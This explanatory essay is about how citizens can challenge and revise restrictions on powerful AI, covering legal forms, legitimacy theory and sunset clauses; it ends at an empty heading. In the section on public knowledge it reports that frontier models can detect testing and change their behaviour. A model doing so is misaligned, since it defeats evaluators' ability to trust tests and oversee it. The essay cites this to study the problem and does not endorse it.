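# How citizens can contest, review and change restrictions on powerful AI

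## What does it mean to contest a restriction on AI?

A restriction on AI is a limit, binding or voluntary, on how anyone may develop, release or use artificial intelligence. Many of the newest restrictions concern frontier models, the most capable systems at a given time, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train. Contesting a restriction means challenging the decision behind it in the hope of tightening, loosening or removing the limit.

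Restrictions on AI became part of ordinary electoral politics in the United States in 2026. In June a federal department cut off two Anthropic models, then allowed them back eighteen days later. In July Illinois passed a law on frontier developers. In November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, the large computing sites that train and run AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. What voters can do about a restriction depends largely on its type and who imposed it.

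### Forms and authors

The lightest restrictions are disclosure duties, which require a developer to assess its own risks and publish how it manages them. Laws in California and New York and parts of the European Union's AI Act mostly work this way, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The Illinois act adds an outside check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as going well beyond the California and New York laws.

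A licence requirement forbids an activity until an authority permits it. The US Commerce Department imposed one in June 2026 on exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the letter to Anthropic ending the requirement said a licence was "no longer required".

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, and a developer that trains a model using more than that number comes under the law. Usually the threshold only determines who must meet the law's other requirements. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The bill also provides for an emergency order, which restricts a model immediately, before the usual procedure is complete. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the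 Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days. The summary describes the July version of the bill, which its sponsor is rewriting.

Moratoria and bans are the bluntest forms. A moratorium is a temporary prohibition, such as the three six-month halts to data center development that voters in Maine approved in November. On the same day voters in California, Florida and Ohio passed five outright bans on building data centers, by the count of Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. (In Washington "moratorium" has also meant a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which would have stopped the restrictions and left AI alone. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.)

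Government departments also write general rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centers abroad. Governments can also bind themselves by treaty. The Council of Europe opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in 2024, which sets principles for governments but doesn't limit how capable a model may be.

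Companies set the remaining restrictions, and it can be unclear who decided on them. In June 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small set of vetted organisations. It had not planned to limit the release but did so because the White House asked, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A citizen who objected would have had to work out whether to complain to the company or to the government.

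### Contesting a decision and contesting a rule

Scholars use the phrase "public contestability" for two quite different things.

Suppose a state agency uses an AI system to help decide who receives food assistance, and the system wrongly flags an applicant. To contest the decision, she has to know that AI played a part, and she needs somewhere to object and someone with the power to correct the error. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) defines a law or policy as publicly contestable when an affected person can use it to get notice, challenge the decision and see it corrected.

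Gaikwad and colleagues looked for those protections in North Carolina's rules for its own AI systems, read 49 governance documents from 19 states, and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. They call the pattern they found "visibility-first governance". Requirements that help the state know which AI systems it runs have taken effect, while the protections a person could use are still advice, proposals or internal instructions. One North Carolina framework orders agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it includes a disclaimer that it creates no enforceable right. The applicant can still use the ordinary appeals open to anyone refused public assistance, but the researchers point out that a person who does not know AI was involved has little reason to raise it. The study examines one state closely, and a gap it reports means only that they found no such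 provision in the documents they had collected by September 2026.

In the other kind of contesting, people act together to challenge the rule itself. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, take the idea from democratic theory. The political scientist Robert Dahl used contestability to measure how far an opposition could challenge those in office, while the philosopher Philip Pettit used it to mean the possibility of challenging political decisions between elections, through bodies such as courts and ombudsmen. Cohen and Suzor argue that a public can contest only if people can organise, power is divided, and information is available from sources other than the decision-maker. They are writing about AI companies, but the conditions seem to apply easily to governments too. For example, a ban is hard to contest if the agency that imposed it is also the only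 body that hears complaints, or the only one with the evidence.

Public contestability in this collective sense is the ability of citizens acting together to challenge a governing decision and have a real chance of changing it. A comment form that no official has to read would not qualify, because it doesn't give citizens that chance.

The food assistance applicant can win her appeal without changing the rule, and citizens can change a rule that has wronged none of them personally. Some challenges to a rule also concern the challenger's own injury. When Commerce cut off the Anthropic models, a customer called Legion LegalTech sued to challenge the restriction, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its developers in Canada.

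### Challengers who want more, and challengers who want less

Some challengers want a limit on AI lifted, while many others want one imposed. Legion LegalTech wanted a limit lifted, as does the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. The association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In the November data center votes, the side favouring limits won 40 of 41 contests.

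Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and the state replaced it with a narrower law based on notice before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, then objected from the other side that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Whatever made Colorado's law open to change was available to people with opposite aims, so anyone judging a procedure for changing restrictions has to consider how their opponents could use it.

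### Statutes, agency rules and executive orders

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and, in the United States, a president or governor normally signs. Changing it requires another statute, like the one Colorado passed. A court can strike down a statute that conflicts with the constitution or some other higher law, but it cannot write a better one.

An agency rule is a binding regulation that a government department writes under a power granted by statute. In the usual American procedure, called notice and comment, the agency publishes a draft, takes written comments from anyone, and then issues the final text. It can amend the rule by repeating these steps. The legislature can override the rule by statute, and a court can annul it if the agency exceeded its powers. The FRONTIER Act would leave a lot to agency rules. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set, among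 other things, the minimum contents of the safety plans that developers must publish.

An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the officials below them. They can issue one with a single signature, and they or a successor can revoke it the same way. An order cannot repeal a statute, so President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws worked indirectly. It directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge those laws, and it withheld certain federal funds from states whose AI laws were "onerous". Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, replied that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

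The executive branch can issue rules quickly, but it can remove the protections in them just as quickly. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to tell people about AI use and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements. Gaikwad and colleagues found that North Carolina's executive branch could create inventories and oversight teams on its own, but only the legislature could create a right to sue. Two bills with enforcement provisions have sat in committee there since 2025.

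Decisions addressed to a single company rank below all of these. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic was one such decision, and the department ended it by letter after two weeks of negotiation with the company.

### Five questions to ask of any design

The legal form gives a first idea of how open a restriction is to challenge. Five questions fill in the rest.

1. Who can start a change? More than half of the November data center measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026); elected officials put the others forward. Someone who wants North Carolina's stalled bills to move has to persuade legislators. In Illinois a city council cannot write its own AI rules at all, because the new act reserves the matter to the state, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

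2. When can they start it? A legislature can usually reopen a statute whenever it sits. Other limits come up on a fixed date, and some are over so fast that a slow challenge is worthless. A court case lasting a year would have been little use to anyone who lost access to Fable 5 for eighteen days.

3. How much support does the change need? It may be a simple majority of legislators, a larger majority, or a popular vote. One Kansas measure bans data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day for ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Local officials who came to regret the ban could not lift it themselves.

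4. What happens if nobody acts? This is the default. An ordinary statute stays in force until someone repeals it. A sunset clause reverses that, so that the law ends unless the legislature renews it. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws on model development for three years and then lapsed unless Congress reauthorised it, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

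5. What information can challengers get? Illinois will make developers publish their audit reports with sensitive passages removed, and will set up a channel through which members of the public can report safety incidents, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Federal practice has been more closed. The voluntary review of new models that Trump ordered in June rests on classified benchmarks. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's 2025 AI plan and by then on his way to a job at OpenAI, complained that what a company must do to win approval keeps changing and is "always a secret, even to the administration itself".

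### An invented example

A hypothetical country bans training any AI model with more than 10^27 operations. A group of hospital researchers wants the limit raised because they think a larger model would help them find drugs, while a federation of residents' associations wants it lowered. The legislature had considered two drafts of the ban.

| Question | Draft A | Draft B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can start a change? | Any legislator; an agency, but only to raise the line | Any legislator; 100,000 citizens, whose petition forces a vote |
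| When? | Whenever the legislature sits; for the agency, at any time | Whenever the legislature sits, with a debate due before the third year ends |
| How much support? | A majority of legislators; for the agency, its own decision after public comment | A majority of legislators |
| What if nobody acts? | The ban continues | The ban ends after three years |
| What can challengers learn? | A yearly summary from the agency | Audit reports and the agency's full reasons, with redactions |

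Draft A gives the researchers two routes and the residents one, because the agency can loosen the ban but not tighten it. The FRONTIER Act appears to have a similar imbalance. According to its summary, the Under Secretary can raise the bill's compute threshold by rule, which would leave fewer developers with duties. The summary mentions no power to lower the threshold. If the legislature deadlocks, the ban survives under Draft A, which suits the residents, while under Draft B the researchers get everything they asked for. The petition helps whichever side can collect signatures.

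Even if the ban continues, it can weaken as training becomes more efficient. Suppose, for illustration, that developers learn each year to get the same ability out of half as many operations. After three years, a model trained at the limit of 10^27 operations would match one that needed 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many when the ban passed. Developers could then legally build something that the law originally prohibited, even though the limit hadn't changed. The residents would have to win a lower limit repeatedly just to keep the ban as strict as it was at the start. They would also need to know how fast training was becoming more efficient, and developers are best placed to know that.

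## Must a restriction be open to revision to be legitimate?

A government that bans a training run coerces the developer and denies the model to everyone who would have used it. Lifting the ban also exercises power over people, because it exposes them to whatever the model can do. Political philosophers call such power legitimate if it is morally justified. According to an influential line of argument, it is justified only if the people subject to it can effectively challenge it. On this view, a restriction that nobody could reopen would be illegitimate even if it were wise.

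### The argument from domination

Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, compares three things that might justify a state's power over its citizens: the benefits it brings them, the expertise and virtue of its officials, or the fact that it doesn't impose a will of its own on them. Pettit thinks only the last is enough. He draws on a republican tradition dating back to ancient Rome, which often uses the example of a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never interferes and the slave lives comfortably, the slave can do only what the master continues to allow. Republicans call this domination. On this view, an AI agency full of brilliant, public-spirited people would also dominate citizens if nobody outside it could overrule it.

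Every law coerces someone, so Pettit has to explain how a state can legislate without dominating the people it coerces. He requires citizens to share equally in controlling what the state does in their name, but he doesn't require each of them to consent or all of them as a body to command the state.

Pettit argues that if a state is legitimate, citizens who oppose a law should contest it within the system, for example in elections, in the courts or by amending the constitution, and shouldn't try to overthrow the regime. This is different from a duty to obey the law, which Pettit argues comes mostly from the fairness of the laws. Citizens can only contest laws within the system if it gives them ways to do so, so Pettit infers that a legitimate state ought to establish them.

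Legitimacy in this sense differs from justice. A legitimate state can pass a bad law, and a training limit can be open to challenge and still be wrong. Legitimacy also comes in degrees, so a restriction that is hard to challenge may be less legitimate without being illegitimate.

Pettit notes that under any system, people can still contest a law by breaking it publicly and accepting the punishment. This is a poor fallback for AI, because a developer who openly trained a banned model in protest could cause the harm that the ban was meant to prevent.

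In *Freedom and political form*, Axtmann (2019) argues that Pettit asks for too little because his theory leaves out "the people" as an actor able to transform the political order. For example, citizens who can only contest decisions might get a threshold changed while the same few officials and companies keep deciding what to build.

In *Polyarchy* (1971), Dahl paired his measure of opposition with a second one, the share of the population that may take part in it. A regime that allows fierce competition within a small elite scores well on the first and badly on the second. The dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026 looks a bit like that, since most people with a stake in the outcome had no part in the company's talks with the Commerce Department. Dahl's scale shows that a procedure can be open to challenge and still exclude nearly everyone, but it describes whole regimes and doesn't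 prove that each law must be revisable.

### Applying the argument to AI

Cohen and Suzor apply these ideas to AI governance. Their main premise is that nobody can permanently settle what the public interest requires of AI, because people disagree about it and new uses keep appearing. Counting preferences doesn't settle it, because a majority may not notice a threat to a small group. Deliberation can also fail, because a search for consensus can hide who was left out, and whoever runs the process can keep awkward questions off the agenda. If the public interest keeps shifting, a restriction that serves it one year may fail to serve it a few years later.

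The proposed mechanisms are meant to help people organise, to divide power and to make independent information available. Public interest groups should be able to negotiate rules before they take effect, and companies or officials shouldn't choose those groups. Technical standards bodies could let members compete for the chair and publish dissents. Auditors should rotate and should not sell other services to the companies they audit, and employees whose job is to check their own company need protection from dismissal. Members of the public should be able to report incidents and to request company information under rules like those for government records.

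Cohen and Suzor want several channels because one is rarely enough. Their example is robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used automation to demand repayments from welfare recipients. Exposing its errors and illegality took complaints, press coverage, a class action, an ombudsman, Senate inquiries and finally a royal commission.

They call their proposals tentative and admit limits. The right amount of contestation varies with the system and its use, and not every decision should be open to challenge by the same people or to the same degree. Dividing power slows decisions. Outsiders will always depend partly on what companies report about themselves, and giving more groups the right to sue achieves little unless the law contains limits that a court can enforce. The case for contesting a state's restriction is, if anything, easier to make than their case for contesting a company's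 decisions, because a state claims to act for its citizens and a company usually doesn't.

### Legitimacy as the judgment of the governed

Pettit asks whether power is justified, while sociologists in another tradition ask whether the people subject to it believe it is. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) adopts the sociological view to explain why good performance isn't enough for legitimacy. Social media greatly widened access to speech, but the public still came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules. Abiri expects the same reaction to AI systems that work well but whose authority nobody recognises.

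He proposes three conditions under which people are likely to recognise authority over AI as rightful:

- **Integration.** Bodies that the public already accepts as rule-makers, such as legislatures, should adopt the rules, with scheduled occasions for amending them and a way for people to petition for changes and get a response.
- **Familiarity.** Ordinary people should be able to find the rules, follow the reasons for them and see what has changed.
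- **Contestation.** Anyone affected should be able to get an impartial second look by a published deadline. The reviewer needs guaranteed access to the evidence and the power to fix the result, and a public register should show which appeals led to a change in the rules.

He adds that these steps can backfire. If the people consulted don't represent the public, or if appeals never change anything, people learn that the process is for show. He also doesn't think one global design could win recognition everywhere.

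Abiri writes mainly about power that companies and agencies exercise through AI, such as ranking posts or deciding claims. His conditions apply fairly well to restrictions on AI, since a licensing agency also needs authority that people recognise. But a finding he cites makes it hard to derive a duty of revision from his account. Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021) found that legal form alone, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made respondents in China see policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. People can evidently accept rules they have little power to change. On the sociological view, then, openness to revision is one good way to win acceptance, and perhaps the most durable, but it isn't strictly necessary, so the claim that it is necessary has to rest on Pettit's moral argument.

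### How existing arrangements score

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, grades six real arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on standards from political theory. Three of the standards bear on contestation. Legitimacy means that an arrangement gives public reasons that those subject to it could reasonably accept. Accountability means that someone can observe what the overseen party does, make it explain itself and impose consequences. Non-domination, which comes from Pettit, means that the people affected can in practice challenge, review and override decisions.

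| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Non-domination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Strained | Strained |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Strained |
| International nuclear inspections, as a model for AI | Adequate | Strong | Strained |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
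| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Failing |

None of the six scores "strong" on legitimacy or non-domination. Rost judges that the EU AI Act has the best democratic credentials among them, but it leaves unelected technical standards bodies to define terms such as "fairness". Civil society groups also can't get the data they need to audit high-risk systems. The UK institute evaluates frontier models, but a minister created it without legislation, and its mandate changed twice in 15 months.

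Nuclear inspection is a warning that an overseer can hold someone to account without being answerable to the people affected. Inspectors can measure uranium and report violations to a board, and cases can go to the UN Security Council. But the council's five permanent members have nuclear weapons, and the countries forbidden by treaty to acquire them have little control over enforcement.

The grades deserve only moderate weight. Rost designed the standards and did all the grading alone, and he asks for independent raters to test the results. He also points out that the arrangements for the most capable AI are also the youngest and weakest, so six cases can't show which factor causes the poor scores. Some of the grades also measure something slightly different from the power to revise restrictions. The FDA gets "adequate" on non-domination partly because patients can seek another diagnosis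 and doctors can ignore the software, but this is little evidence that either group could get an FDA rule changed.

### A catastrophe cannot be undone by a later vote

The argument for keeping restrictions open to revision depends on the public being able to restore a limit it lifted by mistake. The public can normally do this, but not if the mistake kills a large part of the population.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the best-known version of this worry. Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but there might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons had been easy to make from household materials. Among billions of people, some would have used them, and ordinary policing, which mostly acts after a crime, would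 have come too late. Bostrom argues that a civilisation facing such a technology would need far stronger preventive policing and global governance, which take time to build. He illustrates how far prevention might go by imagining that everyone wears a device that streams video and sound to a monitoring centre. He discusses this system's potential for tyranny and doesn't endorse it outright, but his hypothesis gives a reason to have strong powers in place before anyone knows exactly what they are for.

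On this view, frequent votes look dangerous. Suppose that each time voters reconsider a limit, they have a 5% chance of wrongly lifting it, and that doing so always ends in disaster. If they vote every year, the chance of disaster over ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If they vote every five years, they vote twice, and the chance is 1 − 0.95^2, or about 10%. If nobody can ever lift the limit, the chance of disaster from wrongly lifting it is zero.

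Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, question who gets to decide that a technology is catastrophically dangerous. They argue that the most influential approach to extinction risk, which they associate with Bostrom among others, rests on a moral outlook that few people share. It combines enthusiasm for transforming humanity with technology, the utilitarian aim of maximising total wellbeing, and strong concern for the far future. They also find its definitions ambiguous, and some of its remedies dangerous because a government could use the fear of extinction to justify exceptional powers. They want a more diverse field and democratic control over its policy recommendations.

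This reply shows that unreviewable power carries an irreversible risk of its own. If a small group wrongly concludes that the world needs permanent surveillance, the people who disagree may never get another chance to object. But the reply doesn't show that catastrophes are reversible, and a risk can be real even if an unrepresentative group was the first to describe it.

A permanent limit should also worry the people who most fear catastrophe. The 40% calculation holds only if the original limit was strict enough. As training becomes more efficient, a compute limit that nobody could revise would gradually stop protecting anyone, so someone has to be able to tighten it. A defender of permanence could allow tightening and forbid loosening, but a limit that is too strict also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a drug that a larger model would have helped find.

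A strong power can also be open to challenge if officials can act first and face review soon afterwards. Bostrom himself suggests safeguards such as requiring several independent parties to agree before a surveillance system operates. The objection still provides a strong case for making some limits slow or difficult to loosen.

### What the public knows

Few citizens could say whether a limit of 10^26 operations is too high, or what a model's score on a biological weapons test means, so a defender of expert rule might conclude that public challenges will mostly make restrictions worse.

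Experts may be able to estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, but how much of that risk is worth taking for better medicine is a question of values that their expertise doesn't settle. Pettit's argument about virtuous officials also applies, because knowing more than other people doesn't by itself entitle anyone to rule them.

Most citizens also don't need technical expertise for restrictions to be open to contestation. Pettit (2024), in notes for a lecture, defends appointing qualified, impartial people to specialised bodies, with transparent procedures and suitable checks. He thinks electing them could give them motives that conflict with their job. On this account, citizens can control government partly through expert regulators, provided that others can check those regulators. Citizens' groups can also hire experts, and a citizens' assembly can give ordinary residents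 time to learn.

Sometimes the public is ignorant because someone is withholding information. Rost cites research showing that COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, does so barely better than untrained volunteers. Its methods are simple enough for outsiders to assess, but the company that makes it keeps them as a trade secret. A law could make the company disclose them.

Frontier AI is a harder case because, according to evidence Rost also cites, frontier models can tell when someone is testing them, with an accuracy of up to about 80%, and adjust their behaviour. Even with full disclosure of a model's internals and test results, specialists may therefore be unsure how it will act in use. This weakens the experts' claim to be trusted without review, but challengers also can't show that a restriction is unnecessary if nobody can tell what the model will do. Citizens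 can still contest what should happen under that uncertainty, including whether the developer or its critics should bear the burden of proof. The objection is therefore a good reason to have expert bodies and to be careful with technical details, but a much weaker reason to put the decision beyond challenge.

### People without a vote

A country that loosens its limits on AI may take most of the profit while the whole world shares the danger. Foreigners can't vote on the decision, and people not yet born can't contest it at all. If contestation matters because it protects people from domination by those with power over them, limiting it to a country's voters looks arbitrary.

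Pettit's theory doesn't help much with people whom another country's AI policy endangers. He confines it to citizens, by which he means adult, able-minded and more or less permanent residents, and sets aside how a state should decide who counts. He treats resident foreigners differently because they are formally free to leave. That reasoning doesn't extend to people endangered from abroad, because nobody can leave the reach of a global catastrophe.

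The usual reply is that taking the power of revision away from voters would leave the decision with officials of the same country, who have no better claim to speak for foreigners. People who can't vote can also contest a restriction in some ways. Legion LegalTech went to court over harm to its developers in Canada, and foreign researchers can publish evidence that a limit is too weak. Cohen and Suzor define the relevant public as anyone outside a company who is affected by its products, which includes people in other countries.

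Future people are a harder case because they can't sue or publish either. A permanent rule would bind them though they had no say in it, so keeping rules revisable at least gives them the same power that present voters have. But they will have that power only if they exist, so their interests count both in favour of keeping restrictions open to change and against any change that risks extinction.

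None of this gives the citizens of one country a real say over another country's AI policy. Letting a country's own citizens contest a decision can't fully legitimise it when its worst effects fall abroad. Full legitimacy would take an international agreement, and the people it covers would also need a way to challenge it.

### How much revision the argument requires

The moral argument still holds in a limited form despite these objections. For a restriction to be legitimate, someone other than the body that imposed it must be able to reopen it, and the people subject to it must have a realistic way to make that happen. An agency that could ban a model forever, on secret evidence and without review, would fail this test however good its judgment.

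The argument has much less bearing on how hard the change may be. Pettit counts amending a constitution as contesting within the system, and amendments usually require far more than a simple majority. A training limit could therefore be legitimate by his standard even if the legislature required a two-thirds vote to loosen it. It could also be legitimate if the public had bound itself in advance against a rash decision, or had chosen whether the limit would lapse or continue if nobody acted.

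A procedure can become so difficult that it is effectively impossible to use, but the theory sets no numerical threshold for this. Abiri suggests checking whether people who challenge decisions sometimes win. This check could mislead, because a good restriction might survive every challenge on its merits, and a powerful lobby might win often while everyone else loses. A better sign would be that challengers with opposite aims have each had a fair hearing, and that the outcome depended on their evidence or their public support.

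## What does a sunset clause do, and do legislatures use the occasion?

Getting a legislature to reopen a law is often the hardest part of challenging it, because legislators have other business and the law stays in force while they ignore it. A sunset clause addresses this by ending the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

The idea is old. In the *Federalist Papers*, Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. He argued that legislators would have to vote on the army again "in the face of their constituents", and that the opposition would use each vote to alert the public. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. James Madison replied that lobbying and faction would flourish as each expiry date approached. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) recounts these arguments and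 shows that temporary laws were routine at the time. By the mid-1770s, most colonial legislatures had a committee that reported on which temporary laws needed renewing.

### From the expiry date to the lapse

The legislature first chooses the date on which the law will expire. Ideally, someone evaluates the law before then. Frazier explains in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* that the clause can set the criteria for the evaluation, the majority required for renewal, and whether a renewed law gets another expiry date. The clause can also contain only a date.

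The renewal vote comes next. In the US Congress, a renewal is an ordinary bill, so it can fail at any of the usual stages, such as in a committee whose chairman won't take it up.

If the legislature doesn't renew the law, it lapses and the underlying rules apply again. The lapse doesn't have to take full effect at once. The US Bankruptcy Act of 1800, for example, let cases already under way continue after it expired. An AI law would need a similar provision for audits unfinished on the expiry date.

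Legislatures use several weaker or narrower versions of the same device:

| Form | What should happen by the date | What happens if nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry of a whole law | The legislature passes a renewal | The law ends |
| Expiry of one power | The legislature renews that power | The power ends and the rest of the law stays |
| Forced vote without expiry | The legislature votes on whether to keep the law | The law continues |
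| Review clause | Someone delivers an evaluation | The law continues |

In 1979, Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a bill to force votes in Congress. The president would have sent Congress recommendations on groups of federal agencies on a timetable. If the committees hadn't acted within a year, the recommendations would have gone to the floor of each house automatically. Congress never adopted a general system of this kind.

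Review clauses are much more common, and their record is mixed. Frazier reports that nine US agencies analysed more than 1,300 of their own regulations between 2001 and 2006, but that reviews in this period led to very few changes. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time, though this figure may overstate their effect because some clarifications may be minor. Frazier concludes that the results depend heavily on which administration is in charge. He wants AI laws to have sunset clauses or, if legislators refuse, at least a duty to review.

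### Who gains from a change of default

In 1789 the First Congress debated whether a law taxing imports should expire, and decided that it should. Some members thought an expiry date was unnecessary because a future Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single house could block the repeal.

Suppose, for example, that the strictness of a limit on AI training runs from 0 (no limit) to 10 (a total ban). The member whose vote decides the House prefers 4, the member whose vote decides the Senate prefers 7, and each supports whichever option is closer to their preference. A permanent law sets the limit at 6. The House member wants to loosen it and the Senate member wants to tighten it, so it stays at 6.

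Now suppose the law is about to expire, leaving no limit. The House member is 4 points away from that outcome and would prefer any law up to 8 than no limit. The Senate member is 7 points away and would prefer any limit on the scale. Both would therefore accept any law between 0 and 8, so they can renegotiate. But the House member has less to lose from a lapse and can hold out for something closer to 4.

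An expiry date therefore moves the burden of winning a vote from the people who want repeal to the people who want renewal. It also shifts bargaining power to whoever minds a lapse least. A committee chairman who would be happy without the restriction, and who can keep the renewal bill off the floor, can let the law die or demand something in return for renewing it, even something unrelated to AI.

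*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (Oh, 2015) reaches a related conclusion from a formal model. Renewal depends on the permanent policy underneath the temporary one, and on whether key legislators could accept going back to it, rather than on the temporary policy itself. Suppose that, in the example, an older permanent law had set a limit at 3. The House member, only 1 point away from 3, would now reject any renewal above 5, so the existing law at 6 could not survive unchanged. Whoever drafts a sunset clause therefore also chooses, perhaps without noticing, how strong each side will be when the law comes up for renewal.

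Gersen adds that a law's expiry date affects when people contest it. Temporary laws are probably easier to pass, because opponents can expect another chance. Once a three-year law is in force, few people will spend much effort on repealing it in its second year. This saves everyone trouble, but a challenger who misses the date may wait years for the next one. A legislature can still repeal a law early, as Congress did with the Bankruptcy Act of 1800 two years before it was due to expire.

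### Better information or more lobbying

Gersen thinks expiry dates are most useful when legislators are responding to a new risk, because their first judgement is more likely to be wrong and fear may distort it. A second decision can draw on better evidence after the fear has faded. If the first judgement is probably right, he thinks a permanent law is better.

Ranchordás (2015) makes a similar case for innovative products, arguing that regulators who can't make informed predictions about a product should consider temporary rules that they test and review systematically. They could also use a sunrise clause, which delays the start of a rule so that developers have time to adjust. Antonios Kouroutakis's book *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017) defends sunset clauses by connecting them with the separation of powers and the rule of law, since an executive that wants to keep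 an expiring emergency power has to ask the legislature for it again.

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, rejects much of this optimism. She argues that sunset provisions tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the political process and the resulting laws, partly because every expiry date encourages lobbying.

Gersen's arithmetic helps show how that could happen. Suppose a law is worth v a year to a company, and the company values each year's benefit at a fraction δ of the previous year's. A permanent law is worth v + δv + δ²v + … = v/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, that comes to 10v, while a law lasting three years is worth v + 0.9v + 0.81v = 2.71v. The company should be willing to spend only about a quarter as much to get the temporary law, but it will have to lobby again in three years. Gersen acknowledges that legislators may gain more from a series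 of short deals than from a single long one. Congress has kept a package of temporary tax provisions, known in Washington as "extenders", going in this way since the late 1970s.

Repeated campaigns are probably easier for a trade association with permanent staff than for a residents' group. So if Kysar is right, a sunset clause could give citizens more formal opportunities to challenge a restriction but less influence over it.

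### State agencies on a timetable

The largest trial of sunset clauses took place in the American states. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about half the states followed. These laws mostly put expiry dates on agencies. Supporters, including the campaign group Common Cause, hoped regular reviews would eliminate useless agencies.

Enthusiasm faded within a few years. Agencies had to prepare for the reviews and legislative committees had to carry them out, and many people thought the benefits too small or uncertain to justify the work. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who concluded in 1982 that only "trivial regulations" had gone and that legislatures would probably have repealed most of them anyway. A more favourable study of Tennessee found that legislators there did review agencies more.

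Texas kept its system and gave it a permanent staff. The Sunset Advisory Commission, created in 1977, consists of ten legislators and two members of the public. Its staff review each agency about every twelve years and publish a report. The commission then holds a public hearing and makes recommendations, and the legislature decides. By the commission's count, the state has abolished roughly 40 agencies and merged or transferred the work of roughly 50 more. Most agencies survive with changes to their powers or management. The legislature seems to use the occasion to truly reconsider agencies, although we can't tell from the count how many of the closed agencies would have closed without a deadline.

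Even in Texas, though, the deadline has served purposes other than review. In 2017 the legislature ended its regular session without renewing the board that licenses the state's doctors, because the renewal bill was caught up in a fight over property taxes and which toilets transgender people could use. Nobody was seriously proposing to stop licensing doctors. The governor called a special session, and legislators passed the extension.

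The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* presents this kind of leverage as part of the design. According to the paper, sunset review makes a legislature's threat to close an agency credible, which gives the legislature influence over what the agency does. That may be welcome when an agency has become too close to the governor or to the industry it regulates. But a deadline strengthens citizens only through their legislators.

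### A ban that died without a House vote

The federal ban on assault weapons is the well-known case most like a restriction on AI, because it limited what companies could make and sell. Congress passed it in 1994 as part of a larger crime law and set it to expire after ten years.

In 1996, eight years before the ban was due to expire, the House voted 239 to 173 to repeal it, but the Senate never took up the bill. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a ten-year renewal to a bill protecting the gun industry from lawsuits. Supporters of the industry bill then turned against it, and the Senate defeated the package 90 to 8. The House never voted on renewal, and the ban lapsed that September.

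The House voted to end the ban in 1996 and the Senate voted to keep it in 2004, but neither succeeded, because the default favoured whichever side needed only to prevent a vote. The lapse in 2004 was no accident, since opponents knew the ban would expire if Congress did nothing. But Hamilton had expected legislators to declare their position publicly, and House members never had to do so on renewal.

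### When one person or one appointment decides

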